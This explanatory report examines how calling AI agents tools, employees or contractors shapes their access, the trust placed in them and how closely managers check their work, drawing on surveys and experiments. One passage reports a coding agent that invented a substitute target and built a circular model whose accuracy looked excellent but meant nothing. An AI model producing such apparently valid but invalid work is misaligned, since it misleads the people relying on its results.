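# How the mental categories people apply to AI agents shape the controls they get

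## What does it mean to treat an AI agent as a tool, an employee or a contractor?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions in other software to reach a goal someone has set. It can send an email or change a database record itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August 2026 by the consultancy McKinsey, reported that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

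Organisations have not settled on how to describe AI agents. Some call them tools. Others call them employees, teammates or digital workers, or manage them much as they would an outside contractor, and security staff may see them as a new kind of computer identity. The choice could matter because organisations already have habits in each case for deciding who gets a password, who checks the work and who answers for a mistake. It is unclear whether they apply the same habits to software that they describe in the same way.

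The term "agent" is loosely defined. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, applies four tests instead of choosing a definition. A product must work with little human input, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, make changes in its surroundings, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls without human help and have write access to a computer. Write access makes controls urgent because software that can change things can do damage before anyone reads its output.

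A category is the familiar kind of thing a person takes an agent to be, such as a tool or an employee. Framing means describing an agent in the words of one category rather than another. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) study how managers respond to framing. Emma Wiles explains the idea with a spreadsheet in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. She says people who find an error in a spreadsheet think they made a mistake, but they might think Steve made it if they had started calling the spreadsheet Steve.

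A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system is, what it can do and how it will behave. It is private, so it can differ from the way the system is publicly framed. For example, a manager can hear an agent introduced as a "digital colleague" and still think of it as a spreadsheet. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) borrow a similar distinction from sociology, between frames, which are shared schemas for making sense of events, and interpretation, which happens in one person's head. They interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of news articles and social media posts. One of the three main debates they found was about what an AI system is, with answers ranging from a conventional software tool to a humanlike coworker or companion.

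Access is the data an agent can reach and the actions it can take. Oversight is what people do to check, approve, correct or stop its work. An agent's controls consist of access limits and oversight, which can vary independently. A firm can let an agent read almost nothing and never look at what it produces, or give it wide access and have a person approve each step. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) similarly separates how much control a person hands over, what they do to check afterwards, and how they take control back. Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale of five human roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The scale runs from directing the work to mostly watching it.

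Whom people blame when something goes wrong is also a separate question, because they can blame a system that nobody could discipline. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass relays a manager's account of an agent that staff call Kevin. When an error turns up, the manager says, people talk about why Kevin made a mistake.

### Words, charts and accounts

A firm can treat an AI agent as a tool, an employee or a contractor through the words people use for it, its formal place in the organisation, or the type of account it gets. A firm can do any one of these without the others.

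The easiest way to treat an AI agent as an employee is to describe it as one, because a firm can adopt the language without changing anything else. Vendors supply much of this language. Wiles and colleagues note that Microsoft markets agents as a way to "scale your team" and that Amazon promises "intelligent teammates" in Amazon Connect, its customer service product.

Giving an agent a formal place in the organisation takes more work. Someone has to add it to the org chart, or to a work chart that maps who or what does each task, and then write a job description and set targets. One logistics executive told Wiles and colleagues about an agent that had all of these and counted as an equal peer on the team. Wiles and colleagues reserve the term "AI employee" for agents with a standardised role like this, though the underlying technology is often the same as in an agent that one person operates.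 They argue that staff may dismiss the label as empty talk if no such role exists. In their experiment, the label changed how managers checked documents mainly at firms that already had agents on their charts.

The account is the login the agent works under, which may belong to the person who started the agent or to the agent alone. Of the three, only the account directly limits what the software can do. When an agent requests a supplier's bank details, the finance system checks the login's permissions, not the agent's place in the org chart.

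Wiles and colleagues say an AI employee's role may include, for example, access to data and authority to act. That definition suits their purposes, but if agents count as employees because they have access, finding that AI employees have more access doesn't show that the category predicts it. A fair test has to record the category and the permissions separately. The survey figures on AI employees don't allow this, because they cover organization charts and leaders' language but not permissions.

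### What each category normally brings with it

A tool such as a spreadsheet has an owner, often in the IT department, a licence, and users who answer for what they produce with it, but it doesn't get an annual review. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a report by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), states the underlying assumption that organisations own and control tools fully and expect them to behave predictably once installed. Someone therefore tests the product before purchase, each user checks the results, and a malfunction counts as a defect.

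An employee has a role, a manager and standing access, meaning permissions that last as long as the job and don't have to be requested for each task. The manager checks some of the work, holds reviews, and usually checks less as the employee proves reliable. When the employee leaves, an exit process closes the accounts. Ransbotham and colleagues observe that workers have autonomy and may want different things from their employer. Firms therefore manage them through contracts, incentives and supervision, and treat a mistake as something to learn from.

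Advice to treat AI agents like employees sometimes covers only part of how employees are treated. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents this way, and specifies defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. These measures all supervise or limit the agent, so a firm could adopt every one and still refuse the agent an employee's standing access.

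A contractor has a sponsor inside the firm, a defined job, an end date, and access for that job only. The sponsor leaves most of the method to the contractor and inspects the finished work before accepting it. The nearest equivalent in recent writing on agents is the "service provider" in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, a Fortune commentary by Ferrazzi and Smith (2026). It is one of their five mental models, along with tool, intern, teammate and expert. The person who treats an agent as a service provider sets the outcome, scope, deliverables and standards, and specifies when the agent must ask someone else to review work before approval. The agent has discretion within those terms. Ferrazzi and Smith warn that the person may hand over an outcome and lose sight of the work. They don't include an end date among these terms, though a contractor's end date stops access from outliving the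 job.

### One invoice agent under three categories

Wiles and colleagues illustrate what they mean by an AI employee with a made-up accounts-payable agent named Heath Ledger. It appears on the finance team's workflow chart, has a job title and gets monthly performance reviews. It receives invoices through a shared channel, extracts the supplier, amount and due date, matches each invoice to a purchase order, and drafts a short memo on any discrepancy. It can ask for missing documents or schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run, but a human manager must sign off before any payment goes out.

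The table below gives a hypothetical example. Its employee column lists those duties, and the other two columns show the same software treated as a tool and as a contractor.

| | As a tool | As an employee | As a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Invoices that a clerk uploads, and purchase orders that the clerk's own login can open | The shared invoice inbox, all purchase orders, supplier records and the general ledger, all year round | 3,000 overdue invoices from one newly bought subsidiary, with their purchase orders, until 31 March |
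| What it can do alone | Extract details, find the matching order and draft a memo; the clerk sends everything | Route invoices, chase missing documents and schedule routine payments; it cannot release money | Work through the backlog in any order and query the suppliers on the list; it cannot change the live ledger |
| Who checks it | The clerk, before using each result | A finance manager, who signs off payments and reviews performance monthly | The sponsor, who rules on exceptions as they arise and tests a sample of the finished batch before accepting it |
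| Whom people blame | The clerk | In conversation, often the agent; on paper, the finance manager | The agent's supplier, if the batch misses the agreed standard; the sponsor, for accepting it |

Suppose a fraudster emails the firm a fake invoice that quotes a genuine order number. If the agent is treated as a tool, the fake gets through only when a clerk uploads it and then misses the problem in the memo. If it is treated as an employee, the agent takes the invoice from the shared inbox and may add it to the next payment run, where the finance manager sees it as one line among hundreds. If it is treated as a contractor, the agent never sees the invoice, which is not on the fixed list. Narrow access protects the firm in the contractor's case, while the other two depend on how carefully a person reads.

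A firm can combine features of these categories. It could put an agent on its org chart, as it would an employee, and give it a login that expires on a set date, as it would a contractor. The bank BNY seems to do something similar. It calls its agents digital employees, but its chief information officer, quoted by Ferrazzi and Smith, says that the bank onboards and monitors them with the rigour it applies to its technology in general, and that people remain accountable.

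### How common the employee category is

In July 2024 the human resources software company Lattice tried to apply the employee category literally. Its chief executive announced that "digital workers" would get official employee records, goals, performance metrics, systems access and a manager (Franklin, 2024, *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way*). Many critics asked whether Lattice was equating AI tools with human staff, according to HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024). The company dropped the plan three days after the announcement.

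When Ransbotham and colleagues surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries in spring 2025, 76% said they saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. That figure, often quoted as the view of "76% of executives", is easy to over-read. Only 35% of organisations in the survey had adopted agentic AI, so many respondents were describing something their own organisation did not yet use. When asked about present practice, just 11% said that AI of any kind acted as a colleague in their organisation, against 26% for assistant, and 10% agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority. The 76% figure is evidence that many people think of agents as coworkers, but it is weak evidence of how firms had set their agents up.

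Wiles and colleagues asked 1,261 managers in human resources and finance what their organisations do. Of these, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appear on the company's org or work charts. The paper dates the survey to January 2025, which looks like a mistake, because the trial registration (Bedard 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) gives a start date of 7 January 2026.

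These figures are shares of managers, not of firms, and the managers do not represent the whole economy. A research company recruited them from its network of professionals, all in the private sector. About 85% were in the United States, and more than half worked for firms with over 1,000 staff. Firm size matters because 31% of the managers who reported agents on a chart worked at firms with more than 10,000 people, compared with 17% of those who reported none. BCG sponsored the first survey and employed several of the second's authors, so the two are not fully independent. Even allowing for these limits, the practice is clearly more than a publicity stunt.

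Many organisations either list AI agents on their organisation chart or call AI a teammate, but not both. Among managers who reported agents on a chart, 51% said that their organisation frames AI as a teammate, against 24% of the rest. Of every 100 managers, then, roughly 12 report both, about 18 report only the teammate language, and about 11 report only the chart entry. A researcher who measured only one of the two would misclassify many firms.

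The employee category does not replace the tool category either. Managers at firms with agents on their organisation charts were more likely than other managers to say that their organisation frames AI as a tool (76% against 56%). Since 51% of this group reported teammate language, at least 27% must have reported both. They were also twice as likely to say that their organisation discourages people from using AI (18% against 9%). Perhaps firms that put agents on their charts talk more about AI in all of these ways, or perhaps some respondents tick more boxes than others.

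Individuals mix the categories too. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), a paper on how software developers judge AI agents, describes people who see an agent as both a powerful tool and a potential partner. Users who thought the agent knew more than they did tended to treat it as a partner and expected it to act as a tutor or expert. Users who felt well ahead of it went back to treating it as a sophisticated tool, or at best a junior partner. The same developer could plausibly switch between these views in one afternoon while the agent kept working under the same login.

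## Why would a label change how much people trust and check a machine?

A new label doesn't change an agent's software or its login. If calling an agent an employee changes how many of its errors get through, the reason must be that people use the agent or check its work differently. Researchers have described four ways this could happen. People may apply the rules they use with other people to a computer. They may form expectations from a metaphor before they have seen the system work. They may trust the system more or less than its record justifies, and they may feel more or less accountable for the result.

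Much of the research predates AI agents and concerns robots, chatbots and the controllers that run factories and aircraft. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews studies of machines and of trust between people. It defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it. Reliance is what the person then does. It also depends on workload, time pressure and the effort of switching a system on, so a clerk who distrusts an invoice agent can still pass its work unread when short of time. A label that changes what people think of an agent may therefore have little effect on how they check it.

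### Social responses to computers

People have treated computers like people since the first chatbots. In the 1960s, a program called ELIZA impressed users by imitating a therapist with a few simple rules. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the habit of seeing a mind in such programs the "ELIZA effect", as Anthis and colleagues recount. Later experiments found that people are polite to computers, return favours to them and apply gender stereotypes to them. *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) gives the usual explanation, which is that other people are the main model users have for dealing with something that seems intelligent and acts on its own. Certain cues are enough to make users apply that model, even if they don't believe the machine is human.

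Hinds and colleagues list five such cues from earlier work: natural language, interactivity, a human social role, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike body. The more of them a machine has, the more people should respond to it socially. An AI agent typically converses in ordinary language whatever its owner calls it. Calling it an employee adds a social role, and a name such as Kevin reinforces that role. Staff would then probably treat the agent with the manners they use with colleagues, for example by taking its word on small matters or feeling awkward about redoing its work. A contractor also has a social role, so that label should have a similar but weaker effect, because people are warier of outsiders. Calling the agent a tool removes the social role, but the agent still converses, so the label probably weakens the social response without ending it.

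This explanation is incomplete because people have different rules for different people. An office worker may accept a senior colleague's figures without checking them but go over a trainee's line by line. So we can't predict how closely staff will check software just from knowing that they respond to it socially.

Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) that comes close to changing only the label. Participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, which some of them believed was another operator. Participants who thought that others saw them as less trustworthy were more willing to delegate to the supposed person, but this belief made no difference with the machine. Trust was also more strongly linked to delegation to the machine than to the supposed person. In both groups, trust fell quickly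 when the controller began to perform badly.

The description therefore changed people's reasons for delegating, but it did not shield the controller from the consequences of its errors. However, participants in the experiment were actually deceived, whereas staff who work with an "AI employee" know that it is software, so the effect on them may be weaker.

### Expectations set before use

A metaphor gives people expectations of a system they have not yet tried. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a chatbot for planning holidays. The "chatbot" was one of five customer-support workers, who answered from a fixed database of flights and hotels and did not know what the participant had read about the bot. Except for a control group, which got no description, each participant was told that the bot was modelled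 after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. Earlier raters had judged the toddler and the teenager low in competence and the executive and the professional high.

Two theories made opposite predictions about the effect of a flattering description. Under assimilation theory, it should raise ratings, because people perceive an experience as closer to what they expected than it was. Under contrast theory, it should lead to disappointment, because people notice the gap between what they expected and what they experienced.

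The analysis covered 140 people. Before the conversation, participants who had read a low-competence description of the bot rated its likely usability at 2.41 out of 5, against 3.10 for those who had read a high-competence description. After the conversation, the low-competence group rated its usability higher, at 4.02 against 3.58. They were also more willing to keep using it, at 4.25 against 3.42. These results fit contrast theory. Expecting warmth seemed to have the opposite effect, since participants who expected a warm bot were more willing to cooperate with it.

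All four descriptions were of human beings, yet they produced quite different expectations. The label "employee" is similarly vague about skill. People will expect little of an agent that a firm introduces as an intern and a lot of one it introduces as an expert. A contractor label probably creates high expectations for a narrow job, because firms usually hire contractors for a particular skill. A tool label suggests that the system will do one thing predictably, so an agent that gives different answers to the same question may disappoint its users more if it is called a tool than if it is called a colleague.

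The control group expected almost as much as the people who had read about the executive or the professional (2.99 against 3.10). A modest label may therefore lower people's expectations much more than a flattering one raises them. Firms still have a reason to choose a flattering label, because Khadpe and colleagues found in a further study that descriptions high in competence and warmth led more people to try the system.

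Plainer words can change impressions as well. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave 397 people one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "robot" and "artificial intelligence", and asked what properties they associated with it. A second experiment, with 622 people, used short stories about a decision at work. In one, the decision-maker told a factory worker which machine part to check, and in another it judged a call-centre worker's performance. The researchers changed only the decision-maker's name, which was one of six technical terms or "a manager". The term affected perceived properties, such as complexity, and judgements, such as trust.

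Participants in the second experiment finished in about four minutes and never used a system, so they had little information beyond the label. Langer and colleagues argue that people rely on whatever stands out when they have no other information. If so, a label should matter most in an agent's first weeks and to managers who rarely see its output. A finance team that has read six months of an agent's error logs has better evidence than its job title.

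A label could also change what people check without changing how much they check. For *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) built three AI writing systems with identical functions and presented one as an agent, one as a tool and one as magic. They interviewed 18 writers who had each used one version. The tool version changed where writers expected to have control, and the agent version drew their attention to the ideas the AI had contributed. Similarly, a clerk with a "tool" might check the supplier and amount fields, while a clerk with a "colleague" might read the memo and check its reasoning. Measuring only the time spent checking would miss this difference, though a study of 18 writers can only suggest that it exists.

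### Trust calibration and the decision to check

Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust a system and what it can do. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines "misuse" as relying on automation too much, which can lead people to miss its failures, and "disuse" as relying on it too little. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

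The classic rule for delegation is that people tend to hand a task to a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and otherwise do the task themselves. A label can alter that decision by changing how much they trust the machine, even if the machine and their own skill stay the same.

Suppose an invoice agent is right on 80% of invoices, and a clerk working alone is right on 75% and knows it. The clerk believes the agent is right on 95% when the firm calls it a colleague and on 70% when the firm calls it a tool. These figures are invented, and the labels might have the opposite effect at another firm.

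Under the colleague label, the clerk expects the agent to be 95% accurate, compared with 75% for the clerk, and hands the work over. Each 1,000 invoices then contain about 200 errors. Under the tool label, the clerk expects only 70% accuracy from the agent, does the work by hand and makes about 250 errors. Disuse therefore adds about 50 errors per 1,000 invoices. The clerk who overrates the agent makes the better choice about who should do the work, but bases it on a wrong estimate.

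Whether to check the agent's work is a separate decision that depends on costs. Suppose the clerk can phone the supplier, which costs £2 in working time and always exposes any error. The call is worthwhile if the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of missing it is more than £2.

| Cost of a missed error | Clerk believes the agent is 95% right | Clerk believes the agent is 70% right | True position, at 80% right |
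|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | Expects to lose £1 per invoice, so skips the check | Expects to lose £6, so checks | Loses £4 on average, so a £2 check pays |
| £8 | Expects to lose £0.40, so skips the check | Expects to lose £2.40, so checks | Loses £1.60 on average, so a £2 check does not pay |

When a missed error costs £20, the trusting clerk loses £4,000 on 1,000 invoices to save £2,000 of checking. The sceptical clerk is also wrong about the agent but makes the right decision. When a missed error costs £8, the sceptical clerk spends £2,000 to prevent £1,600 of losses, and the trusting clerk does better. Checking less can therefore be the right choice. Lee and See cite a similar argument by the psychologist Neville Moray, that good monitoring balances the effort of looking against the chance of a failure. But when agents can pay suppliers or change records, a missed error often costs £20 or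 much more, which makes trusting them too much the more expensive mistake.

Experience with a machine should correct a wrong initial belief about it, but may do so slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested 240 people using a simulated AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy on each task. Participants revised their estimates of the system's accuracy in the right direction, but at about half the rate required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next, even though the accuracy had changed.

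In the invoice example, suppose the clerk's 95% belief is as firm as if it rested on 20 past invoices, 19 of them correct. The clerk then checks ten more and finds two errors. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate should fall to 27 out of 30, or 90%, which is the break-even point when a missed error costs £20. If the clerk revises the estimate by only half as much, it falls to 92.5%, and the clerk goes back to skipping checks.

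A clerk who never checks doesn't get even that much evidence. Lee and See note that people monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. The sceptic who checks every invoice sees the agent's real record, and their estimate should drift towards 80%. This suggests that a label does the most lasting damage where it discourages checking, because people then miss the evidence that would correct their trust. Disuse also perpetuates itself, since an operator who refuses to switch a machine on learns little about it.

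Biswas and colleagues also tested the delegation rule and found that beliefs about the AI's accuracy drove delegation more than self-confidence did. The paper is inconsistent about whether self-confidence had a separate effect. Its abstract reports that confidence reduced reliance when beliefs were equal, but its introduction reports no such effect. Either way, a label that changes opinions of the machine could affect delegation more than it would if people weighed the two beliefs evenly.

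Labels may affect the kind of trust people have as well as the amount. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a machine's performance from trust based on its category. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the role. Calling software an employee may lead people to trust it in this way, even though it has not been through an interview, a reference check or a probation period. With a contractor label, this trust rests on the contract. In one study that Lee and See cite, people's trust dropped substantially once they no longer had a binding contract between them. Users of a "tool" mainly have its record to judge it by. One would therefore expect trust in an AI employee to start high and collapse in unusual situations, trust in an AI contractor to cover about what its contract covers, and trust in a tool to follow its results more closely.

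Trust is only one influence on monitoring. In experiments that Lee and See review, people doing several tasks at once, including experienced pilots, missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people whose only task was to monitor caught nearly all of them. A finance manager who approves an agent's payments between meetings is also doing several tasks at once, whatever the agent's title. In one study, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of failures, against 18.7% for low scorers, so high trust and careful monitoring can evidently go together.

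### Who feels responsible for the result

People can think an agent is accurate and still check it because they will have to answer for its mistakes. Hinds and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who felt accountable considered more alternatives before deciding, though too much accountability could make them rigid. A tool cannot share blame, so a person who sees an agent as a tool should keep all the responsibility. If they see it as a colleague, they may feel that some of the responsibility has moved to the agent.

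Hinds and colleagues tested this with 292 students in a mock parts depot. Each student read out items from a list and collected them from drawers. A partner named Chip knew where everything was and carried the bin. Chip was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or the same robot in a metal casing. The man who played the human partner also secretly operated the robot and spoke for it. Written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor. After about 20 minutes, every student received the same mixed scores, so that they all had both successes and failures to explain.

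The students then rated how responsible they had felt for the task, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each average below comes from 32 or 33 people.

| Partner | Subordinate | Peer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.65 | 4.85 | 4.95 |
| Humanlike robot | 4.62 | 4.68 | 4.60 |
| Machinelike robot | 5.24 | 4.92 | 4.88 |

Overall, students felt less responsible with the humanlike robot than with the machinelike one (4.64 against 5.02). They felt most responsible with a machinelike subordinate, which is the closest match to a tool. With a humanlike subordinate, which resembles an AI employee, their score was almost the same as with a human subordinate. Among the older experiments, this one best supports the worry that a humanlike category makes people feel less responsible.

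The experiment is weaker support for the claim that a word can change how responsible people feel, because the clothes and face produced that difference. Only rank depended on wording alone, and it had no significant effect on felt responsibility. Students did accept the roles they had read about: those with a "subordinate" rated their own leadership at 4.54, against 3.58 for those with a "supervisor". They also blamed robot supervisors more (3.83) than robot peers (3.07) or subordinates (3.13), and gave them less credit.

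Across the whole experiment, how much students relied on the robot had almost no correlation with how responsible they felt (−0.06). To measure reliance, the researchers planned five problems, such as a shortage of parts in the right colour, and used video to see whether students consulted Chip about them. Students relied on the humanlike robot slightly more than on the machinelike one, but the difference could easily have been chance. The weak correlation suggests that neither reliance nor felt responsibility is a good stand-in for the other, though the simple, low-stakes task may have hidden a connection.

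This report has no comparable experiment on the contractor label, so the prediction rests on how firms treat human contractors. A sponsor who leaves the method to the contractor may feel little responsibility during the work but a good deal when it is time to accept the result. A contractor label would therefore probably lead to few checks during a job and a close inspection at the end. That would suit an agent processing a batch of old invoices but would work poorly if nobody could reverse the agent's early mistakes.

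### Humanlike design, trust and risk

Recent research supports the idea that people trust a system more when it seems human, though this doesn't hold for everyone. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) ran an online experiment with 1,256 people, using versions of a financial advice system designed to seem more humanlike or less so. They distinguished cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on warmth and emotional connection. Participants who found the system more humanlike trusted it more in both ways, and this trust led them to see less risk in its advice.

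People who knew a lot about finance, however, thought a system was riskier when it seemed more human. This may be partly because a friendly, informal manner can look unprofessional in a field where people value detachment. A humanlike label could therefore relax a novice but make an experienced accountant more wary.

The model in this study starts with how humanlike each person found the system rather than which design they saw. The researchers had good reason for this, since two people can react differently to the same screen. But someone who generally warms to software might both find the system humanlike and trust it, without either causing the other.

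Older findings that Reani and colleagues review are also mixed. In one experiment, humanlike eyes on a gambling machine raised the perceived risk for people who felt powerless and lowered it for people who felt powerful. A manager with an AI "subordinate" presumably feels more like the powerful group, but the experiment didn't involve managing.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

What people say about their trust doesn't reliably predict what they do. Lee and See cite research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to reject the automated aids in practice.

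*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a modern agent. Twenty professionals had 30 minutes to use the same coding agent to build a model that would predict which employees were about to leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Left to itself, the agent invented a substitute for the missing information, then built a model to predict that substitute from the same variables it had used to create it. The model's accuracy looked excellent but did not show whether it could predict who would leave. Of the 20 notebooks participants handed in, 11 contained this flaw.

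Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied and found the task less taxing, but raters did not judge their work to be better. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed, and what they actually delegated mattered much more. Those who delegated more of the work finished more of it but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less.

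Twenty people are too few for firm conclusions, and Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses. Still, the pattern suggests that a study measuring only trust could miss whether people check the machine more or less. If a firm renames its agent and staff then say they trust it more, they may feel more comfortable but check its work as much as before. They could also keep expressing doubts but stop reading the output.

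### Opposite predictions for the employee label

The four mechanisms give fairly consistent predictions for tools but conflicting ones for employees. They predict that a person who sees an agent as a tool will feel responsible for its results, judge it by its record and keep control of the work. If the "employee" label raises trust or makes responsibility feel shared, a manager would be expected to check the agent less. But organisations also hold supervisors responsible for what their subordinates do, so a manager who takes the label seriously might review the agent's work more often than a clerk reviews a spreadsheet, as a conscientious manager would with a new recruit.

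Typologies of AI show how both outcomes are possible. Anthis and colleagues describe several that place systems on a single line from toollike to agentlike, and on such a line it is easy to assume that more independence for the software means less work for the person. Another typology uses two dimensions, the AI's autonomy and the human's involvement:

- A tool has little autonomy and needs little human involvement.
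- A servant has little autonomy and needs a lot of involvement.
- An assistant has a lot of autonomy and needs little involvement.
- A mediator has a lot of both.

An AI employee could be an assistant in one firm, where the manager glances at a monthly report, and closer to a mediator in another, where the manager discusses each difficult case with it. Because the label fits both, the firm's existing habits of supervision probably determine how closely the manager checks the AI's work.

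The evidence for a supervisor's duty is weak. If the word "subordinate" were enough to create one, the students in the parts depot should have felt more responsible for a human subordinate than for a human supervisor, but on average they felt less responsible (4.65 against 4.95). However, they had no staff to manage and no boss to answer to, whereas a real manager's name goes on the payment run. The duty may need a formal arrangement, such as a named reviewer and a record of who approved what, while the word alone is enough to give people a friendlier impression of the software.

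Timing could also reverse the result. A label that implies skill should reduce checking while the machine works well, but after a visible mistake it may cause the disappointment that Khadpe and colleagues found. Lee and See report that people who expect perfect automation can abandon it when it proves imperfect. An experiment that ends before the first mistake could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about a label from one that starts just after it.

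A study that could decide between these predictions would have to change only the label, recruit people who supervise work for a living, and measure the errors they catch separately from the trust and responsibility they report. Wiles and colleagues' experiment, in which managers checked documents under different labels, comes much closer to this than the older studies do.

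## Does calling an agent an employee change how carefully its work is checked?

Calling an agent an employee makes no detectable difference to how carefully most managers check its work. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers who were told that an "AI employee" had drafted some documents found the mistakes about as well as managers who were told that an AI tool had. The label seemed to make a difference only for managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts. When the drafts were attributed to an "AI employee", those managers found fewer errors, asked for a second review more often and assigned less of the responsibility to themselves.

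### What the managers did

The experiment ran in January 2026, in two sessions about a week apart. In the first, the 1,261 managers in the survey also checked a short document, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person's reviewing skill. Of these, 857 came back for the main task. The researchers then dropped 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many as possible of five documents with built-in errors. Managers in human resources got job descriptions and those in finance got budget documents, and they could highlight, flag or comment on anything that looked wrong. Everyone in the same field saw the same drafts. The researchers randomly varied what the introduction said about the author:

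- **AI tool (261 managers):** the manager had used the tool to draft the documents, and had only recently started using it.
- **AI employee (274 managers):** ALEX-3, a generative AI system, had been the manager's direct report for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- **Human employee (278 managers):** Alex had also been a direct report for six months and appeared on the chart.

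These descriptions differ in more than the label, although HCAMag reports that only one detail changed. People might check a new tool more closely than an assistant they have had for six months, whatever it is called. If managers check ALEX-3's work less well than the tool's, its name, reporting line, place on the chart or length of service could be the reason. The comparison is realistic because firms that create AI employees often change several of these together, but it can't show which one matters. The comparison between ALEX-3 and Alex is better controlled because both had served for six months.

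Some managers didn't take in the description. Afterwards, about 76% of the tool group correctly said who had drafted the documents, compared with about 89% of the ALEX-3 group. The researchers kept managers who answered wrongly in the analysis, which preserves the random assignment but probably makes any effect of the label look smaller.

### Precision, recall and F1

The main measure of review quality combines precision, the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, with recall, the share of real errors that the manager flags.

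Suppose the documents contain 20 errors. A manager flags 12 passages, of which 8 are real errors and 4 are fine. Precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and recall is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Either measure is easy to inflate by itself. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall, and one who flagged a single glaring mistake would have perfect precision. The F1 score guards against both:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

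This manager's F1 score is 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 ÷ 1.07, or 0.50. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls closer to the lower of precision and recall. The invented manager is fairly typical, since the tool group averaged 0.71 for precision, 0.41 for recall and 0.48 for F1. Experienced managers therefore missed more than half of the errors on average, even when they thought they were checking a tool's output.

F1 measures what people found, so it is an imperfect measure of how carefully they looked. A manager who read slowly but missed a subtle budget error scores no better than one who skimmed past it. The score also leaves out the 100 managers who didn't submit a review.

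### Asking for a second review

After the task, the researchers asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents as well. When the answer didn't affect their reward, 97% of the tool group said yes, so the answers provided very little information. The researchers then asked again with tickets, the study's form of reward, at stake. Managers who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers who declined kept the tickets they had.

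With equal gains and losses, the request is worth making only for managers who think they have probably missed most of the errors. In the tool group, 46% made the request. This version, in which the request can lead to a loss, is the study's main measure of escalation (asking someone else to review work before approval).

Managers also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and anyone else.

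### The average result

The table shows results for all 813 managers, except for F1, which covers the 713 who submitted a review. Each figure for the two employee groups is the tool group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's description.

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Asked for a costly second review | 46% | 48% | 45% |
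| Responsibility assigned to self | 59% | 58% | 56% |
| Responsibility assigned to the team | 21% | 19% | 33% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | 17% | 0% |

None of the differences between the tool and the AI employee is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so they could plausibly be due to chance. The closest is a three-point rise in the AI system's share of responsibility, which is significant at the weaker 10% level.

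A result like this can mean that a label has no effect or that the study was too small to find one. The first explanation is more convincing for review quality. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a fall of about 4 points in F1 (scored out of 100) to a rise of about 3, so a large average effect is unlikely. The estimate for escalation is less precise. Its interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 11, so the label could still increase requests for review by a moderate amount.

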